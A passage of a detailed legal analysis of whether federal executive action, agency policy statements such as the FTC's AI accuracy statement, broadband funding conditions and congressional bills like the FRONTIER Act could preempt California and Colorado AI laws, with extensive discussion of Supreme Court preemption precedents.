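The Court has also rejected a president's attempt to override state law. In 2004 an international court found that the United States had violated the treaty rights of 51 Mexican citizens, most of them on death row, and called for new reviews of their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that if Congress has not made a treaty obligation enforceable, the president cannot make it binding on state courts by himself.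 Trump's AI policy does not have even a treaty to support it.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the awkward precedent for California. The state had required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could find unpaid claims. The Clinton administration preferred to settle those claims through voluntary cooperation and had signed an agreement with Germany to do so. The Court held 5–4 that California's law interfered with the president's foreign policy, though neither Congress nor the agreement had expressly preempted it.

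*Garamendi* seems to be weak support for overriding SB 53, even though a president's policy defeated a California disclosure law in that case and Trump's order describes AI as "a race with adversaries." The president in *Garamendi* had made agreements with foreign governments, and in *Medellín* the Court treated such cases as a narrow group, mostly about settling claims against foreign countries and their citizens. SB 53 doesn't interfere with any such agreement. A company would have a better argument if the United States signed a pact with China about disclosing the risks of AI models.

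### The Colorado lawsuit

The task force's first known target was Colorado's SB 24-205, the state law that Trump had criticized by name. Governor Polis signed it in May 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," which covered unintended differences in how a system's decisions affected people of different races or sexes, for example in hiring or lending. Colorado lawmakers later postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026.

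xAI sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* recounts, the company argued that the law would force developers to give up objective truth in favor of the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also pointed out that Colorado had exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." Its six claims rested on the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, and the guarantees of due process and equal protection.

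The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law, according to the National Law Review. It argued that Colorado was violating the Equal Protection Clause because companies would have to adjust their systems by race and sex to remove disparities. Federal employment law has allowed claims over unintentional disparities since 1971, so a court that accepted this argument in full might endanger federal law too. The exemption for diversity was probably easier to challenge.

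Neither complaint depended on the president's AI policy. The government relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds Colorado no matter who is president. A victory would have shown that Colorado had violated the Constitution, not that the executive branch can preempt state AI laws.

The case is undecided. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a request both sides supported to put it on hold. Colorado may not enforce the law, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes the rules that implement the law.

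On May 14 Polis signed a replacement. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* describes a much narrower law that drops the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk-management programs and the impact assessments. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about adverse decisions that automated technology influenced. EPIC complained that Colorado had removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

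The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, if the state finishes its rules by then. The Colorado Attorney General's Office took comments on draft rules until October 26. In the National Law Review's view, replacing the old law makes many of xAI's claims moot. The docket showed no ruling on any of them by mid-November.

The law the administration objected to is gone, but it is hard to judge how much the lawsuit contributed, since Polis had asked Congress to override the law and the legislature had already delayed it. Colorado changed the statute itself, which a state may do for any reason, including to avoid the cost of a lawsuit.

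### When an agency's view counts

Agencies are in a stronger position than the president when Congress has given them power to make rules. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a federal banking regulation overrode a California rule protecting homeowners who sold mortgaged homes. The regulation had the same force as a statute because Congress had given the agency broad authority over federal savings and loan associations.

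An agency's opinion about preemption is worth less than a regulation, and the Court has treated such opinions differently from case to case.

*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) is the strongest precedent for agencies. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and sued Honda for not installing a driver's airbag. The federal safety standard let carmakers choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices, and required them in only some cars. The transportation secretary had wanted a mix, partly because he feared a public backlash against airbags. The Court held 5–4 that federal law preempted Geier's claim because it would in effect have required an airbag, which would have obstructed that plan. Justice Breyer gave "some weight" to the Transportation Department's view, noting that it had written the standard and had explained its purpose consistently.

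In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave very little weight to the Food and Drug Administration's view. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug that reached an artery. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against that method of injection. The agency had approved the label, and in the preface to a 2006 regulation it declared that lawsuits like hers interfered with its work.

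Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that the weight of such a view depends on its "thoroughness, consistency, and persuasiveness." The agency had not invited comments from the states on its position, and it had abandoned its older view that state lawsuits helped protect patients. The Court gave the preface no deference and let Levine keep her damages.

The cases came out differently in large part because of what each agency had done before it gave its opinion. The Transportation Department had deliberately given carmakers a choice in a binding standard, and Geier's suit would have taken that choice away. The drug agency had made no binding decision that prevented the manufacturer from strengthening its warning.

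### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. On July 1, 2026, almost four months after Trump's deadline, the commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC statement on AI bias lacks conviction*, some observers had assumed the administration had dropped the idea after Colorado repealed its law.

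The FTC says AI companies have led people to believe that their systems will try to do what users ask, accurately, so a company deceives users if it secretly steers its model toward another aim, such as correcting what it sees as historical injustice. Unintentional errors by a model do not count as deception. The FTC also says that obeying a state law does not excuse the deception, in a passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

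The FTC then argues that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." It objects that the revised Colorado law might still make AI companies liable when their customers use the product to discriminate. The FTC fears that companies will quietly alter what their models produce to avoid that liability.

This is the administration's best argument because it relies on an act of Congress, as *Virginia Uranium* and *Garcia* require. It does not matter that Congress passed Section 5 long before chatbots existed. If a state ordered companies to make their chatbots give a false answer about vaccines and hide the change from users, companies could not comply without deceiving people, and Section 5 would almost certainly prevail.

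EPIC replies in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that the FTC is trying to get around Congress, which considered a ban on state AI laws but did not pass one. EPIC also argues that no deception occurs, because a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination. For example, someone who applies for an apartment expects the landlord's software to treat applicants lawfully. On this view, a company that tests its system for bias and corrects it is giving people what they already expect.

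EPIC adds that discrimination by algorithm is probably an unfair practice under Section 5. It cites the FTC's case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, in which the commission found that the company's facial recognition system had harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers in particular. The FTC faulted Rite Aid for failing to test the system's accuracy. Some state AI laws require similar testing, so the FTC's new position is hard to reconcile with its position in that case. Under *Wyeth*, that inconsistency would reduce the weight a court gave to the FTC's opinion.

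The vaccine example shows that EPIC goes too far when it claims that complying with a state law can never violate Section 5. EPIC also cites a poll in which 75 percent of people wanted companies to prove that AI systems used for jobs, loans and housing do not discriminate. That is evidence of what people want from the law, which is slightly different from what they expect when they type a question into a chatbot.

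But the most serious problem for the FTC's theory is in its own statement, where the agency accepts that a company may avoid deception by telling users, clearly enough, that its model has other aims. A company could then obey both Colorado's law and Section 5 by changing its model and disclosing the change. Complying with both would be impossible only if the state also forbade the disclosure.

The FTC could still argue obstacle preemption, the theory that won in *Geier*. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests how the argument might go. State liability could push developers to alter their models in ways that are hard to disclose fully, which would make deception more common. The firm also says it is unclear whether a general notice, such as one telling users that outputs comply with antidiscrimination law, would satisfy the FTC. But in *Geier* the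 state claim threatened a specific choice that a federal regulation had given carmakers. Section 5 contains a general ban on deception and gives developers no comparable choice about bias.

Finalizing the statement would change little. It would tell companies how the FTC intends to enforce Section 5, but it would not bind judges. The FTC can write binding rules against deceptive practices, but Congress requires a slow procedure that the FTC has not followed here. Judges must also decide for themselves what "deceptive" covers, since the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies on unclear statutes in 2024. The FTC did better than the drug agency in *Wyeth* in one respect, because it asked for comments on its view of preemption.

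The statement could still affect companies that never go to court. A company that fears an FTC investigation may do less to comply with Colorado's requirements, which is why EPIC describes the proposal as a threat. Companies may also challenge the FTC, and Arnold & Porter expects some to argue that terms such as "objectivity" are too vague and that the government would be punishing them for opinions in their models' output.

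This theory fits the three California laws poorly because none of them requires a model to replace a true answer with a false one. SB 53 and AB 2013 are disclosure laws, and SB 243's notice that a chatbot is a machine prevents a kind of deception. SB 243 does require operators to change how a chatbot responds to talk of suicide, but they must publish their protocol for doing so.

### The FCC and telecommunications

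The FCC's interest in state AI laws began before Trump's order. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the FCC examine whether such laws interfered with its work, according to Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* That autumn the FCC asked which state and local rules slowed the building of wired networks. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission opened consultation* reports that the FCC also asked, in one paragraph of the inquiry, whether state AI laws might do so.

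Under section 253 of the Communications Act, states may not prohibit a company from providing telecommunications services, and the FCC may preempt state laws that do. That power is hard to connect to AI. A city that refuses permits for fiber cable can stop a telephone company from serving its residents, but a California rule on publishing training data does not obviously stop any company from providing telecommunications services.

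The attorneys general of 22 states, including California, and the District of Columbia told the FCC in December 2025 that preempting state AI laws would go far beyond its authority. Two of them are Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). EPIC (2026) and two other groups likewise argued that Congress had not given the FCC jurisdiction to preempt state AI rules.

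The courts have already rejected a similar attempt by the FCC. In 2017 it repealed its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, saying it lacked authority to impose them. It also barred states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court struck down that ban in 2019, reasoning that an agency without authority to regulate a subject generally can't stop states from regulating it. California's net neutrality law survived an industry challenge in 2022.

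The disclosure standard in Trump's order faces the same objection, because the FCC would first need a statute that lets it tell AI developers what to disclose. If the FCC had that authority, its standard would be a bigger threat to SB 53 than the FTC's theory, because it would cover the same subject as SB 53.

### Conditions on broadband money

The federal government can sometimes get a state to change its laws by paying it. In 2021, Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program to extend internet service. After planning their networks, states have about $21 billion left over from the program, which federal officials call non-deployment funds. Trump told the Commerce Department to deny this money to states with "onerous" AI laws, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." He also asked agencies to consider withholding other grants unless states agreed not to enforce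 such laws while receiving the grants.

The leading case on such conditions is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the transportation secretary to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the condition, 7–2. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that Congress must state a condition clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting, and that the condition should relate to the purpose of the spending. It also must not require states to violate the Constitution, and it must not pressure them so much that they have no real choice.

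A state could use several of these limits against the AI condition:

- Congress wrote the drinking-age condition, but it did not mention state AI laws in the broadband statute. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities over immigration policy without authority from Congress.
- States joined the broadband program years before anyone told them that their AI laws might matter.
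- Safe roads have an obvious connection to drunk driving. The connection between broadband and a law on chatbots is much thinner.

The administration's implicit reply, as Lawfare describes it, is that the statute lets federal officials consider AI policy when they decide whether a state's plan for the money is in the public interest. Trump also told the Commerce Department to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband networks. A commentator in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* saw this as an attempt to establish the connection that *Dole* requires.

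California would have trouble proving coercion. In 2012 the Court held that Congress had put "a gun to the head" of the states by threatening to withhold all their Medicaid money, which was more than a tenth of the average state's budget. California's allotment under the broadband program is about $1.9 billion, less than 1 percent of its annual budget. Its better argument is that Congress never attached this condition.

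House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) made that argument in a March 10 letter to the official running the program, reminding her that Congress had meant to give states flexibility in using the money. No court has had to decide the question. *New BEAD*, an undated post on the consultant's blog POTs and PANs, complained that officials had opened a small part of the $21 billion for more construction and given no guidance on the rest.

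### Whether the government has sued California

California has the most to lose from the order because it has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Trump told the Commerce Department to list laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Critics of California's SB 53 and AB 2013 would say both laws fit that description.

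Even so, the federal government does not seem to have sued over a California AI law. Broadband Breakfast's November review mentions only the Colorado case. xAI is challenging AB 2013 in federal court, but on its own behalf.

The Justice Department could not join xAI's challenge to AB 2013 the way it joined the Colorado case. In Colorado, it used a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that gives the government a right to enter equal protection cases of public importance, but the AB 2013 case includes no equal protection claim. The department would have to either ask the judge for permission to join or file a supporting brief.

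The task force could also bring a new suit. The Institute for Law & AI points out that Trump authorized the task force to use any legal theory the department can find, including the dormant Commerce Clause. But the government would face the same precedents as a private company, including the pork case, and a judge would owe no special deference to its view of the Constitution.

California's constitution requires an appellate ruling before the state's privacy agency can stop enforcing its rules on automated decisions, so neither the order nor the FTC's statement allows it to stop.

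## How far the AI bills in Congress would override California law

A valid federal statute overrides state law, so Congress could displace California's AI laws, which President Trump's order could not do. How many of them a statute displaced would depend on a few words in its text, and members of Congress have tried several wordings since 2025.

### The wording so far

The ten-year ban the House passed in May 2025 had the broadest clause. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, and generally applicable laws that treated AI like other technology that does a comparable job. The House also exempted laws with criminal penalties, partly so states could keep prosecuting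 people over child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

The Senate rewrote the House's ban as a condition on new broadband money, and senators struck the rewritten version 99–1 that July.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, was much narrower. Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Under the draft, states could not enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) quotes the draft's definition of development, which covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happened after deployment and enforce generally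 applicable laws.

In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire federally licensed auditors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the transparency and audit rules would also expire after three years.

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides that no state may "adopt or enforce any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a "Covered Subject Area." The three areas are disclosing information about catastrophic risks, having outsiders audit how a developer handles those risks, and reporting safety incidents to government. Section 9 has no expiry date. LegiScan's *US HB9925*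 (2026) listed the bill in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The FRONTIER Act would protect more companies from state law than it would regulate. Its federal duties apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only if the developer has also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. But section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, so even a company with no federal duties would be free of state duties in the covered areas. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

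Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a Senate bill, according to Stan (2026), *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so the override could be as broad as the 2025 ban or as narrow as section 9. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

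On November 19, Trahan outlined floor preemption, which would leave stronger state laws in place. The outline has no statutory language for a court to apply, but the approach is close to what California's attorney general had asked Congress for.

### Whether Congress may forbid state rules without making its own

The 2025 moratorium imposed no safety duties on AI companies, so Alvarez's report for the Center for American Progress distinguishes it from preemption. In Alvarez's account, preemption replaces state rules with federal ones, while a moratorium only suspends them. Courts make this distinction differently, based on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the sports-betting case.

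A 1992 federal law barred most states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey's voters approved it at casinos and racetracks in 2011. A first attempt to legalize it failed in court, and the legislature then repealed the state's ban for those places. The NCAA and the professional leagues sued.

Justice Alito, writing for the Supreme Court, held that Congress could regulate sports betting itself but could not order New Jersey to keep its ban. The leagues argued that the federal law was ordinary preemption. Alito answered that a preemption provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and must be "best read as one that regulates private actors." The betting law gave private people no rights or duties and only restricted what legislatures could do.

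Hung doubts that a bare ban on state AI laws would pass this test. But unlike the 1992 law, which stopped states from permitting an activity, the AI ban would have stopped them from restricting one, and a company can hold freedom from restriction as a federal right. Alito explained the Airline Deregulation Act this way. Congress passed it to get government out of setting fares, so it did not replace state price rules with federal ones. Since 1998 Congress has also barred states from taxing internet access, without imposing a federal tax instead.

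Hung's objection would therefore probably fail against most of the House text. It is stronger where the ban would have stopped a state from controlling its own officials' use of AI, because that part of the ban gives private parties no obvious right. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by exempting a state's own purchase and use of AI. The Senate's 2025 version raised a different question, because a state could have avoided the ban by turning down the federal money.

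### What counts as a state "law"

Neither the 2025 ban nor the two House bills of 2026 mention state constitutions. That omission is unlikely to protect a state constitutional right from preemption, as PragerU's failed suit against YouTube showed.

It is less clear whether such clauses cover duties that judges have created, such as the duty to take reasonable care. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued the maker of a motorboat's engine for not fitting a propeller guard after his wife fell from the boat and the propeller killed her. Federal law barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from the federal standard. The Supreme Court unanimously read those words to mean only statutes and regulations, and let the negligence claim proceed.

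The 2025 ban and the June draft also used the phrase "law or regulation," so they might not have preempted a negligence suit even without their exceptions for general laws. *Sprietsma* helps a privacy claim less, because the right itself is in a text that voters enacted, even though judges wrote the test in *Hill*.

The FRONTIER Act adds "order, or other requirement." The Supreme Court has long read "requirement" to include court-made duties, and did so again in *Monsanto v. Durnell* on June 25, 2026. John Durnell had persuaded a Missouri jury that the weedkiller Roundup should have carried a cancer warning. The federal pesticide statute forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Hjelmaas reports in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the Court voted 7–2 to bar claims like Durnell's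 when the Environmental Protection Agency has registered a pesticide and approved its label without a cancer warning.

Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that the verdict would force Monsanto to add a warning that federal law did not require. The law firm Dechert expects the decision to affect over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, which Congress has regulated under similar clauses. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented. She thought the majority had wrongly put national uniformity ahead of consumer protection, according to News From The States.

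SB 243 lets people sue companies over companion chatbots, but this would not save the law from preemption, even though all three clauses restrict what a state may "enforce." In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court barred frequent flyers from suing under Illinois's consumer fraud statute because the state had written the standard, even though no state official was involved. The Court let them sue for breach of contract because the airline itself had made the promises at issue. A chatbot company's promises to its users would probably remain enforceable for the same reason.

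### How savings clauses work

*Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II* (2026) was a good result for people who rely on savings clauses. Shawn Montgomery was hurt in a truck crash and sued C.H. Robinson, the freight broker that arranged the truck's load, arguing that it should have known the trucking company was dangerous. A federal statute preempts state laws related to trucking prices, routes and services, but its savings clause preserves "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles" (quoted by the lawyers Davis and Wilde).

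In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed two lower courts that had ruled for the broker. Justice Barrett's opinion assumed that the statute would otherwise preempt the claim and held that the safety exception saved it, according to Steptoe & Johnson's *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers*. All the parties agreed that the exception's phrase "regulatory authority," which sounds like a reference to agencies, included court-made duties, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*.

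The FRONTIER Act similarly preserves a state's "authority" to do four things:

- enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers
- regulate how companies and individuals deploy and use AI, as long as developers get no new duties about building, testing or releasing models
- protect minors from harm caused by AI
- set rules for the state's own purchase and use of AI.

After *Montgomery*, a negligence suit against a developer would probably fall under the first item, even though *Durnell* suggests that the word "requirement" in section 9(b) would otherwise cover it.

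But the savings clause limits only section 9. Elsewhere, the bill makes licensed auditors immune from state claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The one exception is a new federal claim for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and the plaintiff must prove that claim by clear and convincing evidence. California's constitution could not restore the right to sue an auditor for carelessness.

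Savings clauses also do not prevent implied preemption. In *Geier*, the airbag case, the federal statute provided that meeting a federal safety standard did not excuse anyone from common-law liability. The Court still held the suit preempted because it would have undermined the Transportation Department's plan. An AI developer might argue that a jury cannot find a model's release negligent after a licensed auditor has approved the company's safeguards. That argument would be weaker than Honda's in *Geier*, because the FRONTIER Act calls for "minimum requirements" for safety plans and does not promise developers a choice among safeguards.

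### Four California rules under each text

The privacy claim in this table is a suit under the 1972 amendment, like the one against Clearview AI. The last column covers a hypothetical federal law that combines an ordinary floor clause with duties like those in the FRONTIER Act.

| California rule | 2025 ban (House text) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act | Floor preemption, as Trahan outlined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
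| SB 53: safety frameworks and incident reports | Preempted: "otherwise regulating" AI models | Preempted: "specifically regulating the development" of a model | Doubtful, probably preempted: "new substantive obligations" | Doubtful: depends on whether it is "more protective" |
| AB 2013: training-data summaries | Preempted: "otherwise regulating" AI models | Preempted: "specifically regulating the development" of a model | Probably survives: not about "catastrophic risks" | Survives: no weaker than any federal rule on the subject |
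| SB 243: companion chatbots | Preempted: "otherwise regulating" AI systems, with no criminal penalty | Disclosure survives as a "post-deployment" rule; suicide protocol doubtful | Survives: outside the "Covered Subject Area" | Survives: no weaker than any federal rule on the subject |
| Constitutional privacy claim over face recognition | Doubtful: a "generally applicable law" must treat other technology "in the same manner" | Survives: "general applicability" | Survives: outside the "Covered Subject Area" | Survives: no weaker than any federal rule on the subject |

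The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is "aimed at" SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Whether the clause would override SB 53 is uncertain because the word "new" in it can be read two ways. If it means created after the federal act, the clause would not cover SB 53's duties, which would already be in force. If it means additional to the federal duties, the parts of SB 53 that match them might survive.

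A company would argue, reasonably, that neither reading fits the sponsors' stated purpose. But under *Franklin* the Court looks first to a clause's plain wording, and a summary from a sponsor's office is weak evidence against that wording. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting "new" or by naming the three state laws.

SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because they concern how a company treats its employees, not what it discloses about risk. That matters because the bill has none of its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the new rules.

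If the rest of SB 53 were preempted, California's attorney general could choose to receive companies' federal reports and sue over violations of the federal rules. The maximum penalty would rise from $1 million per violation to $1 million per violation per day. But California could not sue a developer while the US attorney general was suing over the same violation, and would have to suspend its own case if the federal government sued later.

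AB 2013 is much more likely to survive preemption under the FRONTIER Act than under the June draft. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives it as the first example of a law the draft would preempt, because it burdens startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act covers disclosures about a model's training only where they relate to assessing, monitoring, communicating or mitigating catastrophic risks. xAI could argue that a list of datasets helps outsiders judge whether a model has learned how to make a weapon, but a summary mainly about matters such as copyright and personal information has little to do with that.

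The suicide protocol in SB 243 shows why the June draft's line between development and deployment is hard to apply. DLA Piper thought the draft would not affect companion-chatbot laws. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* warns that the line is less clear when a law requires a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release. An operator might comply by retraining the model or by adding a filter after deployment. If filters worked so badly that retraining was the only realistic option, the operator would have a much stronger argument for preemption. The FRONTIER Act avoids this question. It also expressly preserves laws protecting minors, including rules on content that promotes self-harm, so California's stricter rules for minors should be safe from section 9.

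The 2025 ban is the only one of these texts that seriously threatens the privacy claim. The privacy clause does not single out AI, but the House also required a generally applicable law to treat AI "in the same manner" as other systems with comparable functions. In the Clearview case, Judge Grillo focused on how the company extracted faceprints from public photographs. Clearview could argue that only AI systems do this, so a ruling against faceprints would in practice apply only to AI. Hung discusses the ban's effect on a Portland ordinance that restricts face recognition. A law like Portland's would have had little chance of surviving under the House text because it names the technology.

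### The argument over breadth

Charlie Bullock, who works on AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal plan yet for overseeing the most advanced models, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

Bullock notes that no existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so courts would have no direct precedent for it. He considers it narrower than "relating to," the broad phrase in the airline act, but broader than "expressly regulates," which appears in the federal law on spam email and covers only state laws that name the subject. He expects judges to look at what a state law does, because they have done so with comparable clauses.

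His main example is the slaughterhouse case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California argued that its ban on selling the meat of animals that could not walk did not regulate slaughterhouses. The Court disagreed because the ban in effect controlled how slaughterhouses operated, and because any state could otherwise have avoided preemption by regulating sales.

On this reading, Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly preempt not only SB 53 and its counterparts but also AB 2013, a Texas statute that forbids developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, the revised Colorado law, and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. The Texas and AB 2013 examples are convincing. He seems too confident about Colorado, since its revised law mainly requires companies to tell people about decisions that a system has already influenced. These notice duties look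 like rules on use, whether or not the draft would preempt any duties the law places on developers.

Bullock worries most about laws that states have not yet written. He expects states to pass stronger safety laws from 2027 to 2029 as models become more dangerous, but the draft would have blocked those laws during that period. He also thinks Congress moves so slowly that a weak federal compromise might last for years.

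The sponsors point out that companies build advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," Obernolte and Trahan wrote in an op-ed that DLA Piper quotes. Trahan's office adds that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules.

Bullock supplies some of the best evidence for their side. Under SB 53, xAI has published a bare safety framework that describes its practices in general terms, and he sees no realistic way for California to demand more. The Commerce Department could set a minimum standard of quality. Illinois requires independent audits, but developers choose and pay the auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write rules against shopping for lenient ones. A federal ceiling might therefore protect Californians better than SB 53 does. That depends on how seriously the Commerce Department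 takes the job, and Bullock notes that Secretary Howard Lutnick has been skeptical about AI safety.

Bullock said he would accept a "one-to-one" exchange, in which Congress would displace state laws only on the subjects that federal law covers. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to this than the June draft did. One of its sponsors, Scott Peters, credits researchers and advocates with improving the bill (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

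But section 9 of the FRONTIER Act may leave states able to require safety measures, because it covers only disclosure, audits and incident reports. California could not make a developer publish its plan for shutting down a dangerous model, but section 9(b) would not clearly stop the state from requiring a shutdown switch, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have done. Frazier and other supporters of a national standard most dislike this kind of rule, and they could still challenge it under the dormant Commerce Clause or argue that it conflicted with the federal scheme. A court might also infer a broader ban on state rules from the savings clause, which protects rules on the use of AI only if they put no duties on developers about building or releasing models.

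Even a narrow preemption bill faces opposition from members of both parties. In June, Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release.

### Who would decide that a state law is "more protective"

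Floor preemption would let California keep stronger laws, but someone would have to decide which laws are stronger. Congress has handled that decision in several ways.

Under the financial privacy law of 1999, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decides whether a state law gives people greater protection. Under HIPAA, the health department has defined "more stringent" by regulation, and judges apply that definition in disputes. The Clean Air Act gives California the most control of the three. The state itself determines whether its car emission standards are at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate," and the Environmental Protection Agency may reject that finding only if it is arbitrary. The agency can still refuse California a waiver on other grounds.

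Two rules are easiest to compare when they limit the same thing, such as grams of pollution per mile. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are harder to rank because only the federal bill requires independent audits and only SB 53 protects whistleblowers. They also cover different companies. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's corresponding duties apply to those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Of these duties, a developer with $100 million in annual revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would face only the federal ones. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million would face only California's.

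If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it might decide that the federal one was stronger and strike down all of SB 53, including the parts with no federal counterpart. If it compared them provision by provision, much of SB 53 would survive and developers would have to follow both laws, which is the patchwork that supporters of a national rule want to avoid. The Clean Air Act specifies that state and federal car standards are compared "in the aggregate", and an AI statute would need a similar instruction.

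It may also be unclear whom a law protects. A law that made developers publish more of their safety tests would give the public more information, but might help people misuse a model. In Colorado's view, a law that made companies adjust their systems to reduce racial disparities would protect job applicants, but the Federal Trade Commission thinks such adjustments can deceive users. If Congress left this question to an agency, the answer could change with the administration. Under the FRONTIER Act, that agency would be the Commerce Department, which Trump has already told to list "onerous" state AI laws.
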